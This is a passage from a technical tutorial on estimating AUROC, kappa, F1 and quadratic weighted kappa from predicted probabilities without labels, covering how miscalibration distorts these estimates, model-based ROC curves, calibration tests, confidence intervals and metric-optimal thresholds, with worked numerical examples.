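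All four versions rank the cases identically, so anyone who chose between them by expected AUROC would pick the most overconfident one. Expected AUROC also can't detect a reversed ranking. If we replace every original score s with 1 − s, measured AUROC drops to 0.20 but expected AUROC stays at 0.80.

### Why spread matters more than a shift

Take two cases with different scores, and suppose that exactly one of them is positive. According to the scores, the odds that it is case i rather than case j are pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) to pⱼ(1 − pᵢ). Dividing both by (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ) leaves the odds of pᵢ to the odds of pⱼ. So only the ratio of the two odds matters, and multiplying all the odds by 3 doesn't change it. Squaring the odds squares the ratio. Here is the implied chance that the higher-scoring case is the positive one:

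| Groups compared | Original or shifted | Overconfident | Underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

A shift affects expected AUROC only by changing how much each pair counts. After the upward shift, group 1 has almost no expected negatives, and pairs between group 1 and the other groups, which are mostly easy to order, fall from 46% to 36% of the total weight. Pairs between groups 3 and 4, which are hard to order, rise from 10% to 15%. The expected AUROC is therefore 0.77 instead of 0.80.

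In example A, multiplying all the odds by any constant keeps expected AUROC between 0.73 and 0.83. Multiplying all the logits by a constant can move it anywhere from just above 0.5 to just below 1.

Nearly pure shifts occur in practice. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* (2026) describes a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. On 100 patients from outside the development data, its calibration slope was 1.13 and its intercept −1.04, so the predicted odds were about 2.8 times too high. Measured AUROC was 0.718, compared with 0.708 in development. An error of this kind should distort expected AUROC fairly little, although adding up the scores would greatly overestimate the number of patients affected. By contrast, most of the hallucination judges described earlier had slopes below 0.6, so an expected AUROC computed from their raw probabilities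 would probably be far too high.

### The model-based ROC curve

The same number is the area under a curve. A measured ROC curve counts each case as either a positive or a negative. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021), in *Model-Based ROC Curve*, instead count a case with score p as a fraction p of a positive and a fraction 1 − p of a negative. At each threshold,

expected recall = sum of the scores above the threshold / sum of all scores

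expected false-alarm rate = sum of (1 − score) above the threshold / sum of all (1 − score)

For the overconfident scores, the two curves pass through these points:

| Groups above the threshold | Measured false-alarm rate | Measured recall | Model-based false-alarm rate | Model-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

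Joining the model-based points with straight lines gives an area of 0.92 again. The slope of each segment is proportional to the odds of the score, so the slopes always fall from left to right. A model-based curve is therefore always concave, and its area can't be below 0.5.

Medical statisticians call AUROC the concordance or c-statistic, and Vergouwe and colleagues proposed estimating it by simulating outcomes from a model's predictions. *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings* (van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues, 2016) replaced the simulation with a closed formula, the model-based concordance. Sadatsafavi and colleagues later introduced their curve and proved that the area under it equals the model-based concordance.

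Sorting the scores and keeping two running totals gives the whole curve without comparing every pair, which would be slow for large datasets. A histogram of the scores is also enough. In *Classification Metrics for Score Histograms*, the blogger deaktator drew 10 million calibrated scores and labels. scikit-learn took about 14 seconds to compute an AUROC of 0.709 from the scores and labels. The histogram calculation took about one second, used no labels and gave nearly the same curve.

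### Sampling labels

Simulation is still useful because it works for any metric and also shows how much the metric would vary by chance. One draws a label for every case from its score, computes an ordinary AUROC, repeats this many times and averages the results. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, recommend at least 100 repetitions per patient.

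Sampling and the formula agree in large samples but can differ considerably in small ones. With only two cases, scored 0.9 and 0.2, both get the same label in 26% of draws, which leaves AUROC undefined. The average AUROC is 0.72/0.74 = 0.97 if we discard those draws and 0.85 if we count them as one half.

The formula also gives 0.85, because its sums pair each case with itself and count that pair as a tie. Leaving out these self-pairs raises the result to 0.97. In example A, the same change raises the expected AUROC from 0.800 to 0.805 with ten people per group, and to 0.8005 with 100.

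Draws with only one class are a bigger problem when positives are rare. With 100 cases and a base rate of 1%, about 37% of draws contain no positives. Byrne proves that, for independent cases from one population, counting such draws as one half gives an average of

(1 − q) × AUROC + q/2

where q is the chance of a draw with only one class. A true AUROC of 0.80 would then appear as 0.69. Averaging only over draws with both classes gives 0.80. (If the scores are fixed and only the labels vary, a smaller difference remains. Each draw divides by its own number of positive-negative pairs, as in Byrne's counterexample, whereas the formula divides once by the total weight.)

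### What a gap between the curves reveals

When a model's AUROC falls at a new hospital, there are two very different explanations. The patients may be more alike, so that even a perfect model would find them harder to rank, or the model's predictions may no longer fit. Sadatsafavi and colleagues separate these with an example. A model has one predictor, X, which follows a standard bell curve, and its predicted logit is simply X. In development this is correct. They then apply the model to four populations:

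| New population | Measured AUROC | Model-based AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in development | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| X varies half as much | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| True logit is X/2 | 0.641 | 0.740 |
| Both changes | 0.584 | 0.641 |

The second and third populations have the same measured AUROC, but only the third has a gap between the two columns, because the model is miscalibrated only on that population. The true logits there are half the predicted ones, the same distortion as in the overconfident version of example A.

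Measured AUROC can also stay the same when it should have risen. Nieboer and colleagues simulated a new population in which the predictor varied 1.5 times as much but had only two-thirds of its original effect. The two changes cancelled out, so measured AUROC was 0.92 in both populations. The model-based value in the new population was 0.96, and the gap between it and the measured value revealed the weaker effect.

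#### When equal curves imply calibration

Sadatsafavi and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated, the measured and model-based curves converge as the sample grows. Equal curves imply calibration if the average score also equals the base rate, but not on their own. For example, if everyone in example A scores 0.7, both curves are the diagonal line, but the model is miscalibrated because the base rate is 0.5.

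The reason is easiest to see from a single threshold. Let g be the share of all cases that score above it. On either curve, the point for this threshold satisfies

π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate = g

where π is the base rate for the measured curve and the average score for the model-based one. If these are equal, both points lie on the same downward-sloping line. A rising curve crosses that line only once, so if the curves coincide, the two points do too. The scores above every threshold then add up to the number of positives above it. Subtracting the totals for neighbouring thresholds shows that the same is true at each score, which is the definition of calibration.

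#### A test without bins

This theorem leads to a test of calibration that needs no bins or smoothing. Its two statistics are the difference between the average score and the share of positives, and the area between the two curves. For the overconfident scores of example A, they are 0.026 and 0.117. The second equals these scores' ECE only by coincidence. Sampling labels from the scores many times and recomputing both statistics shows how large they would be by chance. The test then combines the two p-values and accounts for their coming from the same data.

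Each statistic can detect miscalibration that the other misses. In the simulations, shifts that multiplied the odds by up to about 1.65 left the curves so close that the area statistic rejected calibration only about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. The average score detected those shifts. Sadatsafavi and colleagues say this observation needs theoretical support, and the ratio of odds explains most of it.

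The combined test had its largest advantage over the standard check of slope and intercept when the distortion was S-shaped. In one such simulation, moderate logits were too close to zero and extreme ones too far from it, so a straight line fitted them fairly well. With 1,000 cases, the slope-and-intercept test detected the distortion 22% of the time and the combined test more than 99% of the time. The older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed counts in ten bins, also detected it more than 99% of the time. The combined test avoids the arbitrary choice of bins, but this didn't add power in this case.

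Sadatsafavi and colleagues also applied the method to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease with periodic flare-ups. They fitted two models on 1,074 patients from one trial and tested them on 832 from another. For flare-ups of any severity, the model-based curve in the second trial was close to the original measured curve, but the new measured curve was not. The loss of ranking quality therefore came from miscalibration, not from a different mix of patients. Both parts of the test had p-values below 0.001. For severe flare-ups, all the curves roughly agreed, and the combined p-value was 0.20. This is weak evidence that the severe flare-up model was calibrated, because only 73 patients in the second trial had a severe flare-up.

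A visible gap between the curves may be due to chance. *Model-based ROC*, the tutorial for the authors' predtools software, compares the curves for 400 patients and concludes that the model is not calibrated. The area statistic has a p-value of 0.047, but the combined test, which is the actual test of calibration, gives 0.15. The tutorial also warns against using the test on the data used to fit the model. A logistic regression's average prediction automatically matches the average outcome in those data, so the usual chance variation is missing.

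#### How far off are real models?

Nieboer and colleagues used data from one trial to fit a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. Its AUROC in that trial was 0.71. They then applied the model to 14 other datasets, where the model-based AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 and the measured AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. The two differed most in a dataset where the model-based AUROC was 0.73 and the measured AUROC was 0.85.

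Over the 14 datasets, the expected and measured AUROC differed by 0.047 on average. Assuming the old result of 0.71 for every dataset would have given an average error of 0.056, so the model's own probabilities were only slightly more informative. Sampling noise in the measured values accounts for part of both errors.

Recalibrating before computing the expected AUROC helps if some labels are available. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2019) applied another brain injury model, fitted in Europe, to 3,135 patients elsewhere. The model's expected AUROC was 0.83 from the original probabilities and 0.78 after recalibration of the intercept and slope.

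For small hospitals, an expected AUROC from recalibrated scores can be more accurate than a measured one. The same authors simulated 40 centres with 200 patients each and estimated every centre's intercept and slope with a model that borrows information from the other centres. The typical error was 0.028 for the expected AUROC and 0.047 for the measured AUROC. The drawback was that estimates for unusual centres were too close to the average. In the centre with the lowest true AUROC, 0.664, the estimate was 0.051 too high on average.

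### Judging one model with another model's probabilities

The formula doesn't require the order and the weights to come from the same model, so you can use the probabilities of one trusted, calibrated model as substitute labels for evaluating the others. The resulting estimates can be badly wrong even if the trusted model is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose the trusted model gives everyone in example A a score of 0.5, which is calibrated. All pairs then have the same weight, so every ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.50, including the original ranking, whose true AUROC is 0.80.

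Better weights reduce the error but don't eliminate it. Suppose we use the original scores as weights, and a second model correctly scores the women in group 2 at 0.8 and the men at 0.4. Its true AUROC is 0.8125. A third model reverses those two scores, and its true AUROC is 0.7875. Both models have an expected AUROC of 0.80 because the original scores give everyone in group 2 the same weight, 0.6.

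Ranking by a set of probabilities gives the highest possible expected AUROC under those same probabilities, as the swapping argument in the previous section showed. So when models are compared by an expected AUROC computed from one model's probabilities, no other model can score higher than that one.

To be safe, the judge's score S has to be calibrated given the other model's score T as well:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, T = t) = s

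for every combination of s and t. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, study this property, called cross-calibration, and show that it is stronger than ordinary calibration. The original scores fail it here because, among people they score at 0.6, the second model's score is still informative. The second model's scores do satisfy it with respect to the original ones, and using them as weights gives the correct AUROC for both models.

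Checking every combination takes a lot of data. Strähl and Ziegel simulated an earlier test by Feinberg and Stewart that sorts each of two forecasters' probabilities into five intervals, giving 25 combinations. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities passed only 11% of the time with 10,000 forecasts, and 85% with a million. The test is unusually strict, because a chance deviation in one rare combination is enough to fail it. For AUROC, it is enough that the judge's average score equals the share of positives at each value of T. One can check this weaker condition with a single set of bins on a labelled sample.

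Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, use the scores of all the classifiers together to estimate the probability of each label, rather than choosing a judge. They make these estimates from 20 to 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones, then sample labels from the probabilities and average the resulting AUROCs. Across their experiments, which also covered accuracy and other metrics, the error was 5.1 times smaller than with the labelled cases alone. The method assumes that both sets of cases come from the same population, and it still depends on how well a fitted model describes the scores in each class.

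## How are expected kappa and F1 computed, and how does miscalibration distort them?

Kappa and F1 depend on a threshold, so their expected versions start from decisions instead of pairs. They use the expected confusion matrix from the first section, which sums scores instead of counting labels. *Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE)*, a guide from the monitoring software company NannyML, sets out this calculation case by case.

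For the 40 people in example A, the overconfident scores and a threshold of 0.5 give these totals, with the actual counts in brackets:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Score at or above 0.5 | 16.8 (15) | 3.2 (5) |
| Score below 0.5 | 2.1 (5) | 17.9 (15) |

All four errors make the classifier look better than it is.

### From the matrix to kappa

Three shares of the cases are enough to describe the whole matrix. Let a be the share that are true positives, π the base rate and q the share of predicted positives. Dembczyński, Kotłowski and colleagues (2017), in *Consistency Analysis for Binary Classification Revisited*, write many metrics in terms of these three numbers. F1, for example, is 2a/(π + q). For kappa, we need the two kinds of agreement:

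observed agreement = a + (1 − π − q + a) = 1 − π − q + 2a

chance agreement = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q) = 1 − π − q + 2πq

Chance agreement is how often the predictions would be right if we shuffled them among the cases, an interpretation that *The Dutch Draw* (2022) also uses. Substituting both into the definition of kappa gives

kappa = 2(a − πq) / (π + q − 2πq)

*Never mind the metrics* (2022) has an equivalent formula in the four counts:

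kappa = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FP)(FP + TN) + (TP + FN)(FN + TN)]

With the actual counts of 15, 5, 5 and 15, this is 400/800 = 0.50, as before.

To compute the expected kappa, we estimate a, the fraction of cases that are true positives, by adding up the predicted positives' scores and dividing by the number of cases. We estimate π, the fraction of cases that are actually positive, with the average score. We can count q, the fraction predicted positive, directly, so once the decisions are fixed, miscalibration can affect the result only through a and π.

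### Example A again

The original scores have a = 0.375, π = 0.5 and q = 0.5, so expected kappa is 0.25/0.5 = 0.50. The overconfident scores have a = 0.420 and π = 0.474, which raises expected kappa to 0.73. Moving the threshold for the shifted scores to 0.75 restores the original decisions, as shown in the last row of the table.

| Scores | Threshold | Measured kappa | Expected kappa | Measured F1 | Expected F1 |
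|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Overconfident | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Underconfident | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Shifted upward | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Shifted upward | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When exactly half the cases are predicted positive, expected kappa simplifies to the average score of the predicted positives minus that of the predicted negatives. For the overconfident scores this is 0.84 − 0.11 = 0.73, and for the underconfident ones it is 0.65 − 0.36 = 0.29. Multiplying all the logits by a large enough constant would bring expected kappa as close to 1 as we like without changing any decisions.

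Expected kappa can't be negative, because every predicted positive has a higher score than every predicted negative. If we replace each original score s with 1 − s, measured kappa drops to −0.50 but expected kappa stays at 0.50. Similarly, NannyML notes that estimated accuracy can't fall below 0.5 when the threshold is 0.5.

The two rows for the shifted scores show that one expected metric can be close to its true value while another is wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, expected kappa is nearly right, but expected F1 is 0.09 too high. At 0.75, expected F1 is right, but expected kappa is 0.10 too low. F1 is right there only because expected precision is too high (0.89 instead of 0.75) and expected recall is too low (0.64 instead of 0.75), and the two errors cancel.

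### Why errors in the base rate count twice

Observed and chance agreement both depend on the base rate π. If we overestimate π by 0.1 and hold a fixed, observed agreement falls by 0.1. Chance agreement changes by 0.1 × (2q − 1), where q is the share of cases predicted positive, so it rises by 0.05 if q is 0.75 and falls by 0.08 if q is 0.1.

Usually a is wrong as well. Scores that are too high among the predicted positives raise both a and π, which increases observed agreement. If the scores are too high among the predicted negatives, only π rises and observed agreement falls. For the shifted scores at a threshold of 0.5, observed agreement comes out at 0.73 instead of 0.65, and chance agreement at 0.60 instead of 0.50. Kappa measures observed agreement relative to chance agreement, so most of the error cancels when both are too high.

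When positives are rare, a small calibration error can greatly change expected kappa and F1. Suppose a bank flags 50 of 1,000 payments as fraudulent. Of these, 30 are fraudulent, and the bank misses another 20 frauds among the 950 payments it didn't flag. Kappa is 0.58 and F1 is 0.60. Now suppose the scores of the unflagged payments are all 0.02 too high, which adds 19 to the expected number of missed frauds. Expected kappa is then 0.47 and expected F1 is 0.50, although expected accuracy only falls from 0.96 to 0.94 and ECE is only about 0.02.

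A real change in the base rate also affects kappa. A classifier that gets 75% of positives and 75% of negatives right has a kappa of 0.50 when the classes are equally common, but 0.26 when only 10% of cases are positive. Prati and Johari make the same point about weighted kappa for ordered grades, where a change in base rates can affect both observed and chance disagreement. A lower expected kappa at a new hospital may therefore be correct even if the classifier recognises each class as well as before.

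#### Calibrating for accuracy is not enough

Top-class calibration guarantees the right expected accuracy but not the right expected F1. In the earlier example with twenty cases scored 0.8 or 0.2, expected accuracy is correct, but expected precision is 0.80 instead of 0.90, and expected recall is 0.80 instead of 0.75.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, argue that this problem is common when one class is rare. Networks trained on such data tend to be overconfident when they predict the common class and underconfident when they predict the rare one. A single temperature can correct the average confidence but widen the gap between the classes. Their tool, MOVAL, instead fits separate calibration parameters for each class, so that each class's estimated performance matches its actual performance on labelled data.

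### Ordered grades

Essay marks and stages of a disease are ordered, and confusing grade 0 with grade 2 is worse than confusing it with grade 1. Quadratic weighted kappa accounts for this by penalising each error by its squared distance:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error expected by chance)

*On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) also divides every squared distance by the largest possible one, but that factor cancels. With two classes, the formula gives ordinary kappa.

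For the expected version, each case spreads its probabilities over the possible true grades. Suppose 30 essays fall into three groups of ten. The classifier gives each essay in the first group probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for grades 0, 1 and 2, and predicts grade 0. Adding up the probabilities for all three groups gives this table:

| Predicted grade | Expected number with grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
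|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Eight essays are one grade off and two are two grades off, so the squared errors add up to 8 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 16. By chance, each cell would contain 10 × 10/30 = 3.33 essays, and the squared errors would add up to 40. Expected quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 16/40 = 0.60.

If these probabilities are correct, the expected value of 0.60 is also correct. Squaring each probability and dividing by the sum of the squares raises the expected value to 0.88. This is the multiclass equivalent of doubling the logits. Taking square roots instead lowers the expected value to 0.33. The predicted grades are the same in all three cases.

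Calibrating each grade separately does not guarantee that expected kappa will match measured kappa. The 40-case example from the section on definitions was calibrated class by class but not fully. If we treat its three classes as ordered grades and predict the most probable grade for each case, the expected squared errors add up to 38 and the actual ones to 42. The chance total is also 42, so measured quadratic weighted kappa is zero, while expected kappa is 0.10.

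*Extreme-value forest fire prediction* (2026) uses a similar formula as a training loss, but it compares the real labels with the model's probabilities for each grade. *A simple squared-error reformulation for ordinal classification* (2016) builds its table the same way. An expected metric instead compares each predicted grade with the probabilities of the possible true labels. For the 30 essays, assuming calibrated probabilities, the training version gives 0.36 instead of 0.60, so the two aren't interchangeable.

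### The whole distribution

A single expected value doesn't show how much a metric could vary by chance. Kivimäki and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of every value it could take. Their method, also called confidence-based performance estimation, works like this:

1. Calibrate the scores if necessary, and apply the threshold.
2. Work out the probability of each possible number of true positives among the predicted positives.
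3. Do the same for the false negatives among the predicted negatives.
4. Calculate the metric for every combination of the two counts, and give it the product of their probabilities.
5. Add up the probabilities of combinations that give the same value.

The count in step 2 follows a Poisson binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of successes in independent trials whose chances of success can differ. We can compute it by adding one case at a time. After adding a case with score p, the new probability of k positives is p times the old probability of k − 1, plus (1 − p) times the old probability of k.

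Take a batch of four people, one from each group in example A. The two predicted positives have scores of 0.9 and 0.6. Both are positive with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, neither is with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and exactly one is with probability 0.42. The table gives F1 for every combination, with the probability of each count in brackets:

| | 0 false negatives (0.56) | 1 false negative (0.38) | 2 false negatives (0.06) |
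|---|---|---|---|
| 0 true positives (0.04) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 true positive (0.42) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 true positives (0.54) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

For example, the probability that F1 is exactly 1 is 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.30. To form a 95% interval, Kivimäki and colleagues sort the possible values and repeatedly drop the lowest or highest remaining value, whichever is less likely, stopping before the total probability dropped reaches 5%.

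For larger batches, a bell curve is usually a good approximation. Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, bound its error for ratios such as recall and F1. If Z is the top of the ratio, W the bottom and R the ratio of their means, the variance is about

[Var(Z) − 2R × Cov(Z, W) + R² × Var(W)] / (mean of W)²

For the 40 people in example A, this gives F1 a standard deviation of 0.067, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.88.

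#### What the theorem requires

The earlier theorem, that averaging perfectly calibrated scores gives unbiased estimates for the four cells, has a second condition: cases with the same score must always get the same decision. When both conditions hold, the averages also approach the true frequencies as the batch grows. (The main text of Kivimäki and colleagues' paper pairs three of the four averages with the wrong cells, but the appendix has them right.)

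A threshold on the score satisfies the second condition automatically. If the decisions come from somewhere else, calibrated probabilities can be wrong for the cases with a particular decision. For example, Dervovic and Cashmore hid 30% of the labels at random in the test sets of six datasets and filled them in with different probabilities. The average error in F1 was 0.009 with calibrated scores, 0.062 when they gave every unlabelled case the training data's base rate, and 0.014 when they ignored those cases. The base rate is roughly calibrated over all cases, but it's too low for the predicted positives and too high for the predicted negatives.

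The expected confusion matrix at a given threshold is correct if the average score among the predicted positives equals the fraction of them that are actually positive, and the same holds among the predicted negatives. The scores don't have to be perfectly calibrated. Both averages can be checked with a modest labelled sample from each side of the threshold. They are not enough for a metric that covers all thresholds, such as expected AUROC.

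If the averages are wrong, the intervals are wrong too, and more data narrows them around the wrong value. For the 40 people in example A, the overconfident scores give a 95% interval for kappa of about 0.53 to 0.93, which just excludes the true value of 0.50. With 4,000 people, the interval is 0.71 to 0.75. Dembczyński and colleagues find the same kind of error when people use estimated probabilities to choose predictions. Their bound has one term for the error in π and one for the error in a, and neither shrinks as the test set grows.

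Kivimäki and colleagues tested their intervals on 10,000 simulated batches of each size. The 90% and 95% intervals contained the actual value about as often as they should, or slightly more. But the simulation drew each label independently, using its score as the probability of a positive, so the scores were calibrated by construction. The test therefore confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the intervals will hold for a real classifier.

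### Ratios in small batches

There are two ways to calculate expected F1, and they give different answers in small batches. The first is to put the expected counts into the F1 formula, as in the table for example A, and the second is to average F1 over all possible labels. *Optimal Decision-Theoretic Classification Using Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* (2015) distinguishes two related goals: doing well on a population's confusion matrix and doing well on average over test sets of a fixed size.

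For the batch of four, the expected counts give an F1 of 0.75, but the average F1 over the table above is 0.735. They differ because the number of positives in the denominator varies along with the number of true positives. A ratio isn't linear in its denominator, so its average generally differs from the ratio of the averages. The average can also be higher, as with recall, which averages 0.78 while the expected counts give 0.75.

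The two calculations always agree for accuracy and precision, because those metrics have fixed denominators. They also agree for kappa when exactly half the cases are predicted positives, because π then cancels out of kappa's denominator. But with a higher threshold, where only the person from group 1 is a predicted positive, the expected counts give a kappa of 0.40 and the average kappa is 0.44.

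*Optimizing F-Measures* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2012) calculates the exact average as a sum over the two counts, as in the table, and proves that this average approaches the population's F1 as the test set grows. Dembczyński and colleagues extend the result to many other metrics and show why the shortcut based on expected counts is so accurate. Errors proportional to the counts' random deviations average out to zero, leaving only much smaller terms. In their experiments with F1, the remaining error shrank in proportion to 1/n for a batch of n cases. In example A, it falls from 0.015 with four people to less than 0.001 with 40.

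Kivimäki and colleagues found an average error below 0.001 for batches of 100. They recommend the full distribution for small batches and, if no interval is needed, the shortcut for batches of roughly 500 or more. But their simulated scores mostly came from populations in which positives were fairly common, and the error depends more on the number of positives than on the number of cases. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are predicted positives with a score of 0.1 each, and the other 990 scores add up to 1. The expected counts give a recall of 1/2 = 0.50. But the batch has a 13% chance of containing no positives, which would leave recall undefined. Kivimäki and colleagues' software then sets recall to zero, which lowers the average to 0.44.

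### When labels depend on each other

The intervals also assume that the labels are independent given the scores. If they aren't, the intervals can be far too narrow, but the expected counts are still correct, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are related.

Suppose everyone's chance of being positive in example A is 0.1 higher than usual on half of all days and 0.1 lower on the rest, perhaps because of an outbreak. The original scores are still perfectly calibrated over many days, but precision is about 0.85 on the high days and 0.65 on the low days. For a batch of 4,000 people from one day, the method gives a 95% interval for precision of 0.73 to 0.77, which contains neither value. F1 is about 0.77 on the high days and 0.72 on the low days, and both values are outside its interval of 0.74 to 0.76.

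Kappa is unaffected here because it equals the difference between the shares of positives among the predicted positives and the predicted negatives, and both shares move by the same amount. If some days instead made the cases easier to tell apart, with higher chances above the threshold and lower ones below it, kappa would vary too. In both situations, spreading the batch over many days reduces the day-to-day variation, but taking a larger batch from the same day does not.

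Uncertainty about the calibration map has a similar effect. If the map overestimates probabilities slightly, it does so for many cases at once, so the errors don't cancel. Welinder, Welling and Perona (2012), in *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration*, include this uncertainty by sampling in two stages. They use a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones to estimate how scores are distributed in each class. They draw one plausible pair of distributions, use it to draw labels for all the unlabelled cases, calculate the metric, and repeat. Because each repetition uses a different pair, the results vary more than they would with a single fixed map.

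Their method assumes that the scores in each class follow a standard distribution, such as a gamma distribution. On one set of handwritten digits, the scores didn't fit this assumption well, and the estimated precision and recall were biased. Sampling can account for uncertainty about the gamma distribution's parameters, but not for the possibility that the scores don't follow a gamma distribution.

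## How should predictions be chosen to maximise kappa, F1 or another metric?

The same calculation that uses scores to estimate how good existing decisions are can also be used to choose decisions. One calculates the expected metric at every possible threshold and uses the threshold with the highest value. Errors in the scores can then lead to both worse decisions and a wrong estimate of how good those decisions are.

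### Fixed costs

If every outcome has a known cost, the threshold follows from the costs alone. The rule, as Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states it, is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost given the case's probabilities. Write C with a subscript for the cost of a true positive, false positive, and so on. A positive prediction for a case with probability p costs p·C_TP + (1 − p)·C_FP on average, and a negative one costs p·C_FN + (1 − p)·C_TN. The two are equal at

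threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP)

The simpler formula in the first section is for cases where correct decisions carry no loss. If an operation carries a loss of 10 whether or not the tumour is malignant, and leaving a malignant tumour alone carries a loss of 100, the threshold is 10/(10 + 90) = 0.10, which is the threshold recommended for ADNEX.

Overconfident and underconfident scores don't change decisions at a threshold of 0.5, because no score crosses 0.5. At other thresholds they can. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, the threshold is 2/3. Group 2 of example A has a true chance of 0.6, so it shouldn't be flagged, but its overconfident score of 0.692 is above the threshold. If a miss counts as 1 unit of harm, flagging ten such people gives four false alarms and a total harm of 8, while not flagging them gives six misses and a total harm of 6. *Cost-sensitive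 Multi-class Classification from Probability Estimates* (O'Brien, Gupta and Gray, 2008) shows the same effect with three classes and a naive Bayes classifier that receives one feature twice. The classifier's overconfidence causes no errors when all mistakes are equally bad, but many when some are worse than others.

For a single cost ratio, the scores only have to fall on the correct side of one threshold. Flores and colleagues point out that a model can then support the best decisions even if it is miscalibrated away from that threshold. If the costs or the base rate may vary within known limits, the model has to be calibrated over the whole corresponding range of thresholds.

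Real classifiers often fail even the easier test. Lecture slides by SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, use a dataset of German loans where the theoretical threshold is 3/4. With XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, the threshold with the lowest measured cost was far from that value. (Miscalibration is one possible reason, and a small sample is another.)

### When the threshold depends on the result

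F1 and kappa are ratios, with no fixed penalty for each type of error. Whether one more predicted positive raises either metric depends on how high that metric already is.

Take F1 = 2a/(π + q), where a is the share of true positives, π the base rate and q the share of predicted positives. Now flag a few more cases, a small share ε of the population, whose true chance of being positive is p. The top of the fraction grows by 2pε and the bottom by ε. A fraction rises if what we add has a higher ratio than the fraction itself, so F1 rises if 2p is greater than F1. At the best threshold no such change can help, which gives

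threshold for F1 = F*/2

where F* is the highest F1 that any threshold achieves. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove this for calibrated scores, and *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) gets there in a few lines of calculus. In example A, F* is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.375, so groups 1 and 2 are positive. Since F1 can't exceed 1, its threshold is never above 0.5.

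The same argument works for kappa, which is 2(a − πq)/(π + q − 2πq). The extra cases add 2(p − π)ε to the top and (1 − 2π)ε to the bottom. Kappa therefore rises if p is greater than π + κ(1 − 2π)/2, and rearranging gives

threshold for kappa = (1 − κ*)π + κ*/2

The threshold that maximises kappa moves from the base rate towards one half as the best achievable kappa rises from 0 to 1. A threshold of one half maximises accuracy, while a threshold at the base rate maximises balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positives and negatives that the classifier gets right.

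All of these are cases of a theorem by Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues, in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, which gives the best threshold for any ratio of weighted sums of the four cells. (For metrics outside this family, *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* (2018) warns that the best rule may not treat all the cases exactly at the threshold alike.)

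The formulas for the threshold depend on F* or κ*, which are unknown until the threshold is found. With a few distinct scores, one can try every cut-off. With many, one can guess the best value of the metric and check it, as *Consistent Classification with Generalized Metrics* (2019) does. For F1, one guesses that a value v is possible, flags every case above v/2, and computes 2a − v(π + q). If the result is negative, v is too high. In example A, a guess of 0.7 gives 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05 and a guess of 0.8 gives −0.05, so the best F1 is between them. Repeatedly halving the interval narrows it to 0.75.

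### Example B

The second numerical example has four equally large groups with true chances of being positive of 0.70, 0.45, 0.05 and 0, so the base rate is 0.30. At a threshold of 0.5, only group 1 is predicted positive, so a is 0.175, q is 0.25, and kappa is 0.2/0.4 = 0.50. Predicting group 2 positive as well raises a to 0.2875 and q to 0.5, and kappa becomes 0.275/0.5 = 0.55. Adding group 3 would lower kappa to 0.25. The best kappa is therefore 0.55, and the formula gives a threshold of 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.275 = 0.41.

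Flagging group 2 lowers accuracy from 0.80 to 0.775, because more than half of the group is negative. But it lowers chance agreement more, from 0.60 to 0.50, so kappa improves.

Here is what happens if we distort the scores and then choose the rule with the highest expected kappa:

| Scores | Expected kappa, group 1 only | Expected kappa, groups 1 and 2 | Measured kappa of the rule chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
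| Original | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Overconfident (odds squared) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Underconfident (square root of odds) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
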